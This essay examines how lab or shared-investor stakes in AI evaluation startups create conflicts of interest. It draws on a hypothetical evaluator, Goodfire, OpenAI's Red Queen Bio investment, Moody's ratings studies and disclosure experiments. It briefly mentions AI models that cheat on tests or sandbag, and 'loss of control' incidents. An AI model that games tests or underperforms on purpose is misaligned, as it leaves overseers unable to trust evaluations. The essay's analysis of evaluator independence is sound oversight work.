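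The US Institute of Medicine adopted nearly the same definition in 2009, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. Its committee described a conflict as a risk that exists "whether or not a particular individual or institution is actually influenced".

The primary interest is whatever the judgment is supposed to serve. For a doctor it is the patient's health, and for an evaluator it is an accurate report for the people who rely on it. The secondary interest is anything else the person making the judgment wants, such as money, promotion or the goodwill of friends. Wanting these things is usually fine. Plumbline, for example, has to earn money to exist. Conflict rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than friendship or ambition, although those may corrupt people at least as much.

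Rodwin objects to Thompson's definition in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, arguing that law and public policy already had a clear and agreed concept. That older concept comes from the law on fiduciaries, such as trustees and lawyers, who must put somebody else's interests before their own. It fits evaluators poorly, because a company that a lab hires to test a model may owe no legal duty to the public. Thompson's definition covers readers who rely on the evaluator's report, whether or not the evaluator owes them a legal duty.

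### Conflict, bias and corruption

Suppose a lab owns 2% of Plumbline, an evaluation startup, and Plumbline finds signs that the lab's new model cheats on tests. If the researchers report what they would have reported about any other model, Plumbline has a conflict of interest but no bias. If they stop looking a week early because they would rather not find more, perhaps without realising it, the report is biased. If the chief executive deletes the finding in return for a new contract, that is corruption.

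The National Academies committee said a conflict without bias should not be called a mere appearance of conflict, because outsiders can't see motives and have to judge every conflict by the circumstances. But it also warned against treating anything that looks suspicious to an uninformed person as a conflict. For example, having an office across the street from the lab's does not give Plumbline a conflict.

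An evaluator can face a hard choice without having a conflict of interest. If Plumbline discovers how to make a model help with a cyberattack, publishing the details would inform the public but also help attackers, and an evaluator has good reason to care about both. However, a lab that wants to hide an embarrassing finding can also claim to be worried about attackers.

### The argument in steps

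The case against letting a startup judge a lab that part-owns it, or that shares an investor with it, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The startup's verdict affects how much the lab is worth.
2. The lab can reward or punish the startup, or the startup's owners gain when the lab does.
3. People respond to such incentives, often without noticing.
4. Readers should therefore trust the verdict less than they would trust the same verdict from an evaluator without the tie.

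### Does the verdict affect the lab's value?

Outside reports affect how people see the labs. A recent report about Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development worried people in the field, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Safety failures can also lead to lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

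It is harder to show that a report moves a lab's share price. Anthropic's shares only began trading on 19 November 2026 and rose 17% that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital’s playbook*. Swings that large would make the effect of one report hard to detect.

The possible effect on revenue is easier to estimate. By the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, or $6.75 billion a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If a new model would raise revenue by 5% and a harsh report delayed its release by a month, Anthropic would lose about $338 million in revenue, roughly 77 times the value of its Goodfire shares.

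Most verdicts have no such effect. A report that helps engineers fix a fault before release may save the lab money, and a favourable report that nobody believes is worth nothing to it. The lab therefore has most to gain from influencing the evaluators people trust most.

### Can anyone reward or punish the startup?

A lab can reward a startup without holding shares in it, by offering to buy the whole company. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches, according to The Information. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than four times its February valuation, as IT之家 notes. At four times that valuation, a founder with 10% of Goodfire would have received $500 million for shares worth $125 million in February.

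Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, which has no stake in it. Nothing suggests that the talks have affected Goodfire's work, but OpenAI could make another offer, and Goodfire's owners would know that.

### Who owns whom

When a lab owns part of an evaluator, the lab has the financial interest, so its own judgment is the first at risk. The lab may hire the evaluator instead of a better tester, or recommend it to others, because the lab's shares gain value if the evaluator wins business. The stake doesn't give the evaluator a financial interest in the lab. Goodfire, for example, would be no richer if Anthropic doubled in value. The evaluator's judgment is at risk only if it wants something from the lab or fears losing something the lab provides.

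An evaluator that owns shares in a lab has a more direct conflict of interest. Now that Anthropic is listed, Plumbline could put $3 million of spare cash into Anthropic's stock. If Plumbline then published a report that lowered the share price by 10%, it would lose $300,000, even if Anthropic had made no threat or hint. But Plumbline could end this conflict in an afternoon by selling the shares.

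Plumbline can't so easily get rid of an investor that owns part of both companies. Suppose a venture firm owns 15% of a startup worth $1.25 billion, the valuation Goodfire announced in February, and 1% of a lab worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value at its listing price (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Its stake in the startup is worth $187.5 million, and its stake in the lab is worth $15 billion. A 1.25% fall in the lab's value would cost the firm $187.5 million, as much as it would lose if the startup failed completely.

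The 1% is an assumption, and the $1.5 trillion includes stock options and other shares that Anthropic has not yet issued. Without them, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, according to Khaleej Times.

Menlo Ventures seems to own more than 1% of Anthropic, a stake earlier estimated at $14 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO is a win for venture* reports that the stake was about 1.66% before the listing, worth around $23 billion. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) puts its value at $25 billion at the end of the first week of trading.

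| Holding in Anthropic | Value | Fall that would cost $187.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, including unissued shares | $15 billion | 1.25% |
| 1%, existing shares only | $11 billion | 1.70% |
| Menlo, according to The Straits Times | over $20 billion | under 0.94% |
| Menlo, according to Mint | about $23 billion | 0.82% |
| Menlo, according to Dina | $25 billion | 0.75% |

A 1% stake in Anthropic gained about $2.6 billion on the company's first day of trading, nearly 14 times the value of the assumed stake in the startup.

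These comparisons overstate the temptation, because no single report is certain to hurt the lab. Suppose a harsh report has a one in ten chance of lowering the lab's value by 1.25%. On average it would cost the firm $18.75 million. Softening the report is risky too. If there is a one in five chance that the truth comes out, and the scandal would halve the startup's value, softening would also cost the firm $18.75 million on average. The firm would then have no financial reason to prefer a soft report. It would have one if exposure were less likely. (This ignores the damage that a cover-up would do to the lab itself, which makes softening less attractive.)

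The firm would also need a way to act on its preference, such as a seat on the startup's board.

### Harshness towards rivals

An owner's interests can also make an evaluator too harsh. Anthropic and Menlo own part of Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI. If a damning report led enough OpenAI customers to switch to Anthropic that Anthropic's value rose by 0.5%, a firm that owned 1% of Anthropic would gain $75 million.

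Bad news about OpenAI might also hurt Anthropic, though, by making customers wary of all AI models or leading politicians to tighten the rules for every lab. Goodfire presumably also wants to keep OpenAI's business. These opposing pressures won't necessarily cancel out, and readers can't tell which is stronger. OpenAI does at least include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods in its protocols for assessors.

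Undue harshness is harder to spot than leniency because it looks like rigour. If Plumbline spent six weeks looking for faults in a model from its investor's rival and only two on the investor's own model, it would probably report more problems with the rival's. This could mislead readers even if every finding were true. Publishing the time spent and the tests used on each model would help readers notice the unequal scrutiny.

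### Do people respond without noticing?

A stake could bias Plumbline's work even if nobody there decides to mislead anyone. The National Academies committee cited social science research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions, and that recipients may not be aware of the influence.

The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* describes how scientists may prefer experiments likely to produce marketable findings, or let their interests affect how they read ambiguous data and which statistics they use. Unintentional bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because the people it affects don't know their behaviour has changed.

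Evaluators make similar choices. A tester has to decide whether a model that gave a false answer was lying or confused, and whether three bad responses in a thousand are worth reporting. Each choice may be defensible, but a slight preference for the milder option, repeated fifty times, can change a report without anyone making an error that a colleague would catch.

This premise is stronger for some people than for others. A junior researcher who doesn't know that a lab owns part of Plumbline can't favour the lab for that reason, but the founders do know, and they choose the projects and approve the reports. The research on small gifts is also of limited relevance here, since buying a doctor lunch is rather different from owning shares in a company.

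### How much less should readers trust the verdict?

Even if all the premises hold, a tester with a conflict of interest may still reach the right verdict. Suppose two testers examine the same 100 models, 20 of which have a serious problem, and neither raises a false alarm. The independent tester misses two of the 20, while the tester with a conflict misses or plays down six.

The independent tester clears 82 models, of which two (2.4%) have a serious problem. The other tester clears 86, of which six (7%) do. Most of the second tester's favourable reports are still correct, but they are almost three times as likely to be wrong as the independent tester's.

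A conflict like this makes a company's favorable findings about the lab that holds the stake less believable, but not its unfavorable ones. If a company that Anthropic part-owned reported a serious flaw in Claude, readers would have, if anything, more reason than usual to believe it. They should be more cautious if it reported such a flaw in a rival's model.

### Is the stake too small to matter?

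Anthropic could fairly argue that its shares in Goodfire, worth about half an hour of its revenue, are too small to risk a scandal over. Goodfire also has little to fear from Anthropic as a shareholder, because Anthropic can't demand its money back.

This is mostly right about Anthropic's direct stake. The National Academies committee suggested measuring a financial interest against the income or budget of the people it might influence, and Anthropic supplied only a small part of Goodfire's money. Some caution is still reasonable, because small gifts influence people partly by starting a relationship, and buying shares can do that too. But without special rights or a large contract, a stake of 0.4% is at most a mild conflict. An investor in both companies can't claim that its interest is small if it has $20 billion in the lab.

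### Would an evaluator risk its reputation?

An evaluator's business depends on its credibility. If people stopped believing Plumbline's reports, labs would have little reason to pay for them, so Plumbline would be reckless to soften one for a small shareholder. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have long made the same argument about themselves. Borrowers pay for the ratings, but a flattering rating is worth nothing to them if investors don't trust the agency.

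*Rating Agencies*, by Cole and Cooley, supports this defence with a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound. Some distortion remains because buyers can keep their ratings secret. A lab that commissions a private test may also be able to withhold the results.

In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) model a rating agency whose reputation restrains it only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lax, and it is certain to inflate its ratings once its reputation is good enough. They found some support for this in the years before the financial crisis, when the three main agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to a growing share of subprime mortgage securities, other things being equal.

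An evaluator with less other business can have more to gain from softening a report. Suppose Plumbline can keep a $4 million contract only by softening a report, and there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, which would destroy the company. If Plumbline's other business is worth $100 million, an honest report leaves the company with $100 million, while a softened one leaves it with $93.6 million on average (90% of $104 million). If its other business is worth only $20 million, an honest report leaves it with $20 million and a softened one with $21.6 million on average. Softening the report is more profitable on average whenever the other business is worth less than $36 million.

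Goodfire may be better placed than most evaluators because it can also sell its tools for biological research. A company that only tests frontier models has a handful of possible customers and no other line of business.

Reputation also works only if people discover mistakes. Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, show in a model that trading in credit risk makes agencies more careful, because prices expose their errors. AI evaluators have no comparable market. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, but a model that Plumbline wrongly cleared may never encounter a situation that would make it misbehave. If it does misbehave and the lab has changed it since the test, Plumbline can blame the changes.

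Booms weaken the restraint further. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro argue that the value of a good reputation varies with fees, default rates and competition for analysts, and that ratings are likely to be less accurate in good times. AI evaluators are working in a boom. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion to $81 billion in less than two years, according to The Straits Times.

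Most readers have neither the access nor the expertise to check Plumbline's reports, so they have reason to consider who its shareholders are, even if Plumbline asks them to judge only the reports. The few who can check them may not finish until after the lab has released the model. An evaluator's concern for its reputation protects against bias when it has plenty of other income and its errors are discovered quickly, but few AI evaluators are in that position.

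### Directors' duties and early warnings

A director's legal duty to Plumbline protects its profits from his outside interests, so he is unlikely to openly try to bury a report to protect his venture firm's shares in a lab. But he owes no such duty to the people who read the reports, so the duty doesn't protect a report's accuracy when Plumbline could profit from making it less accurate.

A lab may also want to hear bad news early, because a hidden flaw could lead to a security breach or a lawsuit that costs far more than a delay. OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire while investigating their own models' breaches, which suggests that they wanted answers. A lab with this attitude would encourage the startups it invests in to be strict.

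A lab that wants to know about a flaw doesn't necessarily want everyone else to know. The most convenient evaluator for the lab would report flaws to it in full and play them down in public. The lab's wish for early warning is therefore a good reason to trust private tests, but a much weaker reason to trust published reports. Investors in both the lab and the evaluator may also disagree with the lab about timing, since a fund that plans to sell its shares in the lab next month might want bad news delayed until after the sale.

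### A stake compared with a testing contract

A large testing contract from a lab would usually be a more serious conflict than a small stake. Suppose a startup spends $15 million a year, and a lab owns $4 million of its shares and pays it $5 million a year for tests. If the lab didn't renew the contract, the startup would have to replace a third of its budget or lay off staff, whereas if the lab sold its shares to another investor, the startup would have as much cash as before. The stake can outlast any contract and gives the lab a reason to keep hiring the startup, so having both is worse than having the contract alone.

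### A tool vendor, a private tester and a public certifier

The National Academies committee treated conflicts of interest as a matter of degree. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, the relationship is long and close, and the judge has a lot of discretion. The harm is greater when many people rely on the judgment and the judge is not accountable for it. A lab's 2% stake in Plumbline could therefore be harmless or serious, depending on what Plumbline does.

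Suppose first that Plumbline sells software that customers run on their own models. It issues no verdicts, so the argument barely applies. Customers see the results themselves and can compare them with those of other tools. Plumbline still has some discretion, because it decides which behaviours the software flags and how sensitive it is. If labs began quoting the software's results in their system cards, Plumbline would in effect be a tester. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, which is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, is somewhere in between.

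Now suppose Plumbline tests the lab's unreleased models and reports only to the lab. The lab itself relies on the results, so it has little reason to want flattering ones, though Plumbline may still soften bad news to please a customer. The conflict is more serious if the lab quotes the results in public, because readers can't repeat the tests.

The contract then matters more than the 2% stake. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, show what terms a tester can get. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.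 If Plumbline had similar terms and disclosed the lab's stake, its report would still be worth reading.

The benefits of using a conflicted tester also matter. The committee gave the example of a scientist with a patent on a promising discovery. A medical centre might let him help design an early trial if the trial can't be done safely without him. If Plumbline had the only reliable test for sandbagging, barring it from testing the lab's models would leave readers with no reliable test. It would be better to let Plumbline run the test and have an evaluator with no ties to the lab check the work.

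The conflict is most serious if Plumbline certifies models for the public and the law forbids the lab to release a model without a certificate. If Plumbline refused one, the lab would directly lose revenue, and millions of people might rely on a certificate that they can't check. Plumbline's need to protect its reputation would be less of a safeguard than usual, because labs would have to buy the certificate even if nobody thought much of it. Cole and Cooley argue that regulators' reliance on credit ratings probably distorted the ratings more than having borrowers pay for them did.

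Even a 2% lab stake in a certifier is hard to defend, since the public gains nothing from the lab's investment that another investor's money couldn't provide. A shared investor with $15 billion in the lab and a seat on Plumbline's board would be harder still to defend, even if the lab owned no stake in Plumbline.

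## What the evidence says about judges owned by those they judge

There is very little direct evidence on whether a lab's stake changes what an evaluator reports. The stakes are recent, and evaluators publish too few comparable tests to reveal a bias. Most of the useful evidence comes from other fields, particularly credit ratings and experiments on advice. In one AI case, though, a lab published results from a test it had designed with a startup it had just invested in.

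### OpenAI and Red Queen Bio

OpenAI led a $15 million seed round in Red Queen Bio, according to Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised the startup on the deal. Red Queen Bio develops defences against biological threats that AI could make worse. News of the investment came out on 13 November 2025, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Red Queen Bio to Counter AI-Enabled Bioweapon Threats* (2025).

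The size of OpenAI's stake in Red Queen Bio isn't public. If OpenAI put in $8 million as lead investor, for example, it supplied more than half of the seed money. Anthropic supplied only about 2% of Goodfire's Series A, so Red Queen Bio probably depends far more on its lab investor than Goodfire does.

On 16 December, about a month after the news of the investment, OpenAI published *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). It reports an experiment in which OpenAI and Red Queen Bio tested whether GPT-5 could improve a standard procedure for copying DNA. GPT-5 proposed changes, human scientists tried them in the lab and measured the results, and GPT-5 used those results to propose more changes. From the same amount of DNA, the best version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure.

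The scientists initially tested each version only once. They tested 44 versions of one step, and the best of 44 single measurements is usually partly due to luck. Many of the top eight did worse when retested. The 79-fold figure is more reliable because it comes from three independent repeats of the winning combination.

Most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the cells, which improved the result 36-fold by itself. The change that OpenAI presented as a new biological mechanism improved it 2.6-fold. OpenAI disclosed this and said it didn't expect the new mechanism to replace the standard method for most purposes.

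Other biologists could repeat the procedure, which limits how much either company could exaggerate the result. They would find it harder to check OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 made its discoveries without human guidance, because they would need the full record of messages between the scientists and the model.

### What readers learned about the investment

OpenAI's article describes Red Queen Bio as "a biosecurity start-up" and doesn't mention that OpenAI had invested in it. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, which reported the results first, doesn't mention the investment either. OpenAI wasn't keeping it secret, but readers who missed the news in November wouldn't have learned about it from either article.

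The omission matters more in the Axios article. It quotes Nikolai Eroshenko, Red Queen Bio's chief scientist, who wasn't sure beforehand that GPT-5 could do more than repeat published research. He said it "went meaningfully beyond that" and showed "some glimpses of creativity". Readers would naturally take this as the opinion of an outside scientist who had been won over. They might have given it less weight if they had known OpenAI was his company's lead investor.

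In OpenAI's defence, it never claimed the experiment was an independent evaluation. It helped design the test and published the results under its own name, so readers knew it had an interest in them. Miles Wang, the OpenAI researcher who worked on the project, told Axios that the result was "not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology".

The investment may also have come too late to influence some of the results. Red Queen Bio grew out of HelixNano, an older biotech company. When the founders announced Red Queen Bio, they said HelixNano had already worked with OpenAI, had seen AI models invent new laboratory methods, and would publish soon. If they meant this experiment, at least part of the work came before the investment. Even so, hoping for an investment can make people as eager to please as receiving one.

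### Which result would the investor want?

An evaluator normally pleases a lab by finding few problems. In this experiment, OpenAI and Red Queen Bio both stood to gain from a strong result by GPT-5. OpenAI could show that the model was useful to scientists. Red Queen Bio sells protection against the dangers of capable AI, and its product looks more necessary as models get better at biology.

A strong result could also have been inconvenient for OpenAI, because a model that is very good at biology may need expensive safeguards. OpenAI said it would use the findings to assess biosecurity risks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding what safeguards a model needs. But this experiment used a harmless procedure and a model that was already on sale, so the publicity was probably worth more to OpenAI than any extra safeguards would cost.

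Suppose OpenAI asked Red Queen Bio whether an unreleased model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. OpenAI would want the answer to be no, because a yes could delay the release. Red Queen Bio could make the model seem less capable without falsifying anything, by giving it less time or worse instructions.

The same stake could therefore push one report towards overstating a model's abilities and another towards understating them. A reader who assumed that Red Queen Bio flatters OpenAI's models would correct the second report in the wrong direction. The reader has to work out which answer the lab would have preferred, which requires some knowledge of how the lab plans to use the result.

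### Who owns the evaluators

Some groups that test or assess frontier models have no owners at all, and the ones that do have very different kinds.

| Evaluator | Work | Legal form and owners | Does the lab it assesses own shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Bio | Tested GPT-5 with OpenAI | Public benefit corporation; OpenAI led its seed round | Yes |
| Goodfire | Embedded assessor at OpenAI | Company; investors include B Capital, Menlo, Lightspeed and Anthropic | No, but a competing lab does |
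| Faculty | Embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Company owned by Accenture | No |
| METR | Tested GPT-5.6 Sol | Nonprofit | It has no shares |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability | Government body | It has no shares |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability | Government body | It has no shares |

Red Queen Bio is a public benefit corporation, which offers some protection. Its directors have to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the founders said they set up the company so that its mission would take precedence over any single partnership. But OpenAI still owns shares in the company, which needs investors for its next round as much as any other startup does.

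The table covers only direct ownership. Faculty's parent, Accenture, presumably earns money by helping its clients adopt AI, so it may have an interest in the labs' success without owning any of them. The table could soon be out of date, for example if a lab buys shares in Irregular, which also tested GPT-5.5, at its next funding round.

### Moody's and its largest shareholders

A single experiment can't show whether OpenAI's stake influenced Red Queen Bio. A researcher would need many judgments from an evaluator the lab partly owns and many from one in which it has no stake, preferably about the same models. Such data doesn't exist for AI yet, but it does for credit ratings.

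*Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) examines whether Moody's favoured companies in which its main shareholders had invested. Moody's listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2000. From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway (Warren Buffett's company) and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of it. Both also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated, which made them shared investors, like Menlo.

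The detailed figures here come from an earlier draft, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou's *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), and the published ones may differ. The draft covers 9,550 new bonds from 972 companies. It counts 927 of these bonds as related to Moody's because their issuers each made up at least 0.25% of Berkshire's or Davis's portfolio for a year.

The researchers compared Moody's rating of each bond with the rating that Standard & Poor's (S&P), its closest competitor, gave the same bond. High ratings alone wouldn't show that Moody's favoured related bonds, because Berkshire tends to buy shares in solid companies, which deserve high ratings. Suppose Moody's usually rates bonds one notch (one step on the scale, such as the step between A and A+) lower than S&P does. If Moody's gives Berkshire's companies the same ratings as S&P, it is favouring them by one notch.

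The actual difference was smaller. With each company's size, debts, profits and other factors taken into account, Moody's rated the related bonds 0.467 of a notch higher relative to S&P. The gap came from Moody's being more generous, since S&P was no stricter with these bonds than with others.

Each extra notch from Moody's was associated with an interest rate about 0.26 percentage points lower. On an average bond of $325 million, a rating 0.467 of a notch higher would save the company roughly $400,000 a year ($325 million × 0.0026 × 0.467).

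Moody's was also slower to downgrade related bonds, by about 71 days compared with S&P when both agencies made the same downgrade. There was no significant difference in the timing of upgrades, though only five of the upgrades in the sample involved related companies. A 71-day delay could matter even more in AI, because a lab may have replaced a model by the time the warning appears.

### Could something else explain the higher ratings?

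Moody's favourable ratings appeared only after it listed and gained Berkshire and Davis as direct shareholders. Kedia and colleagues found no such pattern in bonds from the 1990s. If Moody's and Berkshire had simply both been good at spotting strong companies that S&P underrated, Moody's should have given those companies better ratings before it listed too.

Another possibility is that the shared owners made Moody's better informed. To check this, the researchers estimated each company's chance of default from the value of its assets and its debts, and looked at how the price of insurance against default moved when Moody's changed a rating. Neither check suggested that Moody's knew more about the related companies.

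None of the new related bonds defaulted within two years, so counting defaults, which would have been the best check, couldn't show whether S&P was right. The evidence shows only that Moody's was more generous than S&P.

Moody's stock market listing might also explain part of the result. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (2014), by the same researchers, found that Moody's became more favourable to bond issuers generally after it listed, especially to clients that presented a greater conflict of interest. If Berkshire's companies were also valuable customers, Moody's may have favoured them to win their business rather than to please its shareholder.

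Some details in the draft suggest that ownership mattered, though. The favour was larger where the shareholders owned more of the rated company, reaching 0.73 of a notch for the top tenth. It was also larger for Berkshire's companies (0.588) than for those of Davis (0.45), which owned less of Moody's. A general loosening of standards wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

Moody's declined to comment on the ownership study, according to Rutgers Business School (2014). Moody's had criticised an earlier study by Rajgopal, saying that the evidence of bias disappeared when looking at ratings of companies instead of individual bonds. The objection is reasonable because a company that issues fifty bonds counts fifty times in a study of individual bonds. Kedia and colleagues allowed for repeated bonds from the same company when they calculated how reliable their results were, but this answers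 only part of the objection.

Kedia and colleagues also looked for the same bias at S&P, which belonged to the publisher McGraw-Hill. Goldman Sachs was a large, long-standing shareholder of McGraw-Hill for only three quarters of the ten-year period. S&P seemed to favour companies in which Goldman had invested, but they describe this evidence as weak in the published version of their paper.

*Semiparametric Estimation of a Credit Rating Model* (Jiang, 2019) built on this finding, using a different statistical method to study ratings and shared ownership at Moody's. The amount of bias varied with the rating category and with how much the ownership of Moody's and the bond issuer overlapped. Jiang also reports that 90% of the bonds Moody's rated from 2001 to 2016 came from companies in which its shareholders had invested. If any shared shareholder counted as a conflict, Moody's would have had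 one nearly every time it rated a bond, so a useful definition of conflict has to depend on the size of the holdings.

### From bond ratings to model tests

The Moody's study is good evidence that shared investors deserve attention. If Menlo owns 15% of Goodfire, its stake is close to Berkshire's average stake in Moody's, 16.4%, and Menlo also has a board seat. The researchers had no evidence that Berkshire or Davis ever asked Moody's for anything. They suggest that Moody's knew what its owners held and that its staff had reasons to keep those owners happy.

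The study is much less informative about Anthropic's stake of less than 1%. Kedia and colleagues found favourable treatment only where a shareholder had owned at least 5% of Moody's for three years. Shareholders who had held large stakes for less time got no significant benefit. Even Menlo, which first bought Goodfire shares in late 2024, wouldn't reach the three-year mark until late 2027. But a startup that needs another funding round may defer to new investors much sooner than Moody's did.

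Most of Moody's large shareholders were asset managers that issued no bonds, so the study looked at ratings of the companies these shareholders had invested in. It doesn't cover a company that owns part of its own judge, as OpenAI owns part of Red Queen Bio. That relationship is more direct, and one might expect it to have at least as much effect, but the ratings data can't confirm this.

Half a notch of leniency would often make no difference to a model test. If a model is nowhere near able to help with a cyberattack, a slightly generous evaluator would still reach the right conclusion. Leniency matters when a model is close to a threshold, such as the level of ability at which a lab's policy requires more safeguards. The Moody's data provide slight evidence that favours go where they are most useful. In four cases, the two agencies placed a related bond on opposite sides of the boundary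 between investment grade and the riskier grades below. Moody's gave the higher rating each time, but four bonds are far too few to prove anything.

Kedia and colleagues suspect that ownership causes more bias where outsiders can see less, as with complex securities that only one agency rates, but they didn't test this. If they are right, AI evaluation is a worrying case, because evaluators work with confidential models and there is often no second report to compare with the first.

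It would also be very hard to detect. In the earlier hypothetical example, the independent tester found 18 of the 20 serious problems in 100 models, and the tester with a conflict of interest found 14. If each examined only ten models, they would find 1.8 and 1.4 problems on average. Nobody could tell from such small numbers that one tester was missing three times as many problems as the other. Kedia and colleagues needed thousands of bonds to detect a difference of half a notch, and the frontier labs release far fewer models than that.

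Evaluators could make bias easier to detect by testing the same model separately and publishing comparable results. Even a few pairs of reports would help, because a large disagreement would give readers something specific to ask about. The labs would have to spend time giving two evaluators the same access, and more people would have access to the model before release.

### Analysts and their banks' customers

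There is also evidence about judges who rely on business from the companies they judge. In the 1990s, many investment banks sold services to companies while their analysts told the public whether to buy those companies' shares. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, Cain cites figures showing that analysts issued about six "buy" recommendations for every "sell" in the early 1990s, and fifty for every "sell" by the end of the decade.

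Enron, an energy company, paid investment banks $323 million in fees between 1986 and 2001. It went bankrupt in 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Less than a month before the bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed Enron still recommended buying its shares.

These numbers are more striking than half a notch, but they are weaker evidence. Enron's false accounts could have fooled honest analysts too, and the long boom of the 1990s might well have made them optimistic. A fair test would compare analysts whose banks wanted a company's business with those whose banks didn't. Still, a bank that wanted to handle Enron's next share sale had much the same reason to be lenient as an evaluator that hopes a lab will renew its contract.

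### Does telling readers help?

Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest. It takes little effort, and nobody has to give up an investment. OpenAI could have disclosed its stake in Red Queen Bio by adding one sentence to its article.

But readers don't always use such information. Berkshire's and Davis's shareholdings were public, and professional bond investors had good reason to look at them. Yet when Moody's rated a related bond higher than S&P did, the company seemed to save as much interest as an unrelated company would have. Kedia and colleagues could check this for only 1,618 bonds, so investors may have discounted Moody's ratings by a small amount that the study missed.

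Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) report in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can even make advice worse. They divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. The estimators guessed the value of coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely, and each wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

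In the experiment, estimators guessed how much money was in jars, which contained $18.16 on average, and advisers suggested a guess. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, and others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. In one version, the estimator read a note under the suggestion saying that the adviser wanted a high guess.

| What the adviser was paid for | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion | Suggestion minus the adviser's own estimate |
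|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Their average suggestion was $2 above the true value without disclosure and $6 above it with disclosure. An estimator who knew about the conflict would have had to subtract more than $4 from the suggestion to end up closer to the truth than someone who didn't know about the conflict and believed the suggestion they were given.

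Cain and colleagues found that people generally don't discount advice from a conflicted adviser enough. They suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed their conflict of interest. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice may raise the number to compensate. Disclosure may also ease the adviser's conscience, because the estimator has had fair warning.

In a separate experiment, Cain and Moore looked at why people discount biased advice too little. They asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States. The students first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that the person suggesting it wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions pulled the students' answers up or down, and the warnings had no significant effect. People find it hard to ignore a number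 they have seen, even when they know they should.

### Did the result hold up?

The finding about advisers has held up in some later experiments but not in others. The same three researchers reported a follow-up in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated its main experiment, in which advisers suggested house prices. Her advisers also gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict, but she found little or no sign that disclosure changed how recipients responded to the advice. When she combined her data with the original data, recipients who had received a disclosure ended up with less money.

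Ismayilov and Potters (2013) got a different result in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. Their advisers gave deceptive advice equally often with and without disclosure. The advisers didn't expect disclosure to change the other person's decision much, and they didn't consider deception more acceptable after a warning. Neither of the explanations Cain and colleagues offered seems to have applied to these advisers.

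Disclosure can also improve advice if advisers can avoid the conflict. Medical Xpress (2014) describes three experiments on this, the first with 97 pairs of advisers and advisees. The researchers concluded that disclosure can work if it motivates professionals to avoid conflicts, because being able to say "nothing to declare" is a sign of quality. The advisee then doesn't have to work out how far to discount the advice.

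Disclosure may, however, hurt honest advisers. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, ran six experiments with 1,766 people in which advisers gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict. They call the resulting damage to the advisers' standing a "disclosure penalty". Red Queen Bio's work on GPT-5 may well have been entirely sound, and if it was, a disclosure could have made some readers doubt a correct result.

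### What the experiments suggest for evaluators

An evaluator has more to lose from exaggerating than the students who gave advice in the coin-jar experiment. The students were anonymous, gave only a number, and didn't have to worry that the other players would refuse their advice in future. An evaluator signs its reports, hopes to sell more of them, and has to give reasons for its findings. If it skewed those findings to offset readers' suspicion, it would risk having someone check its evidence.

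The easing of conscience that disclosure can bring seems more likely to carry over to AI evaluators. A researcher who has written "the lab owns 2% of our company" at the top of a report may feel that readers have been warned, and might worry less about whether the wording is too kind. None of the published work described here tested this on AI evaluators, and the mixed results with ordinary advisers are a reason not to assume it.

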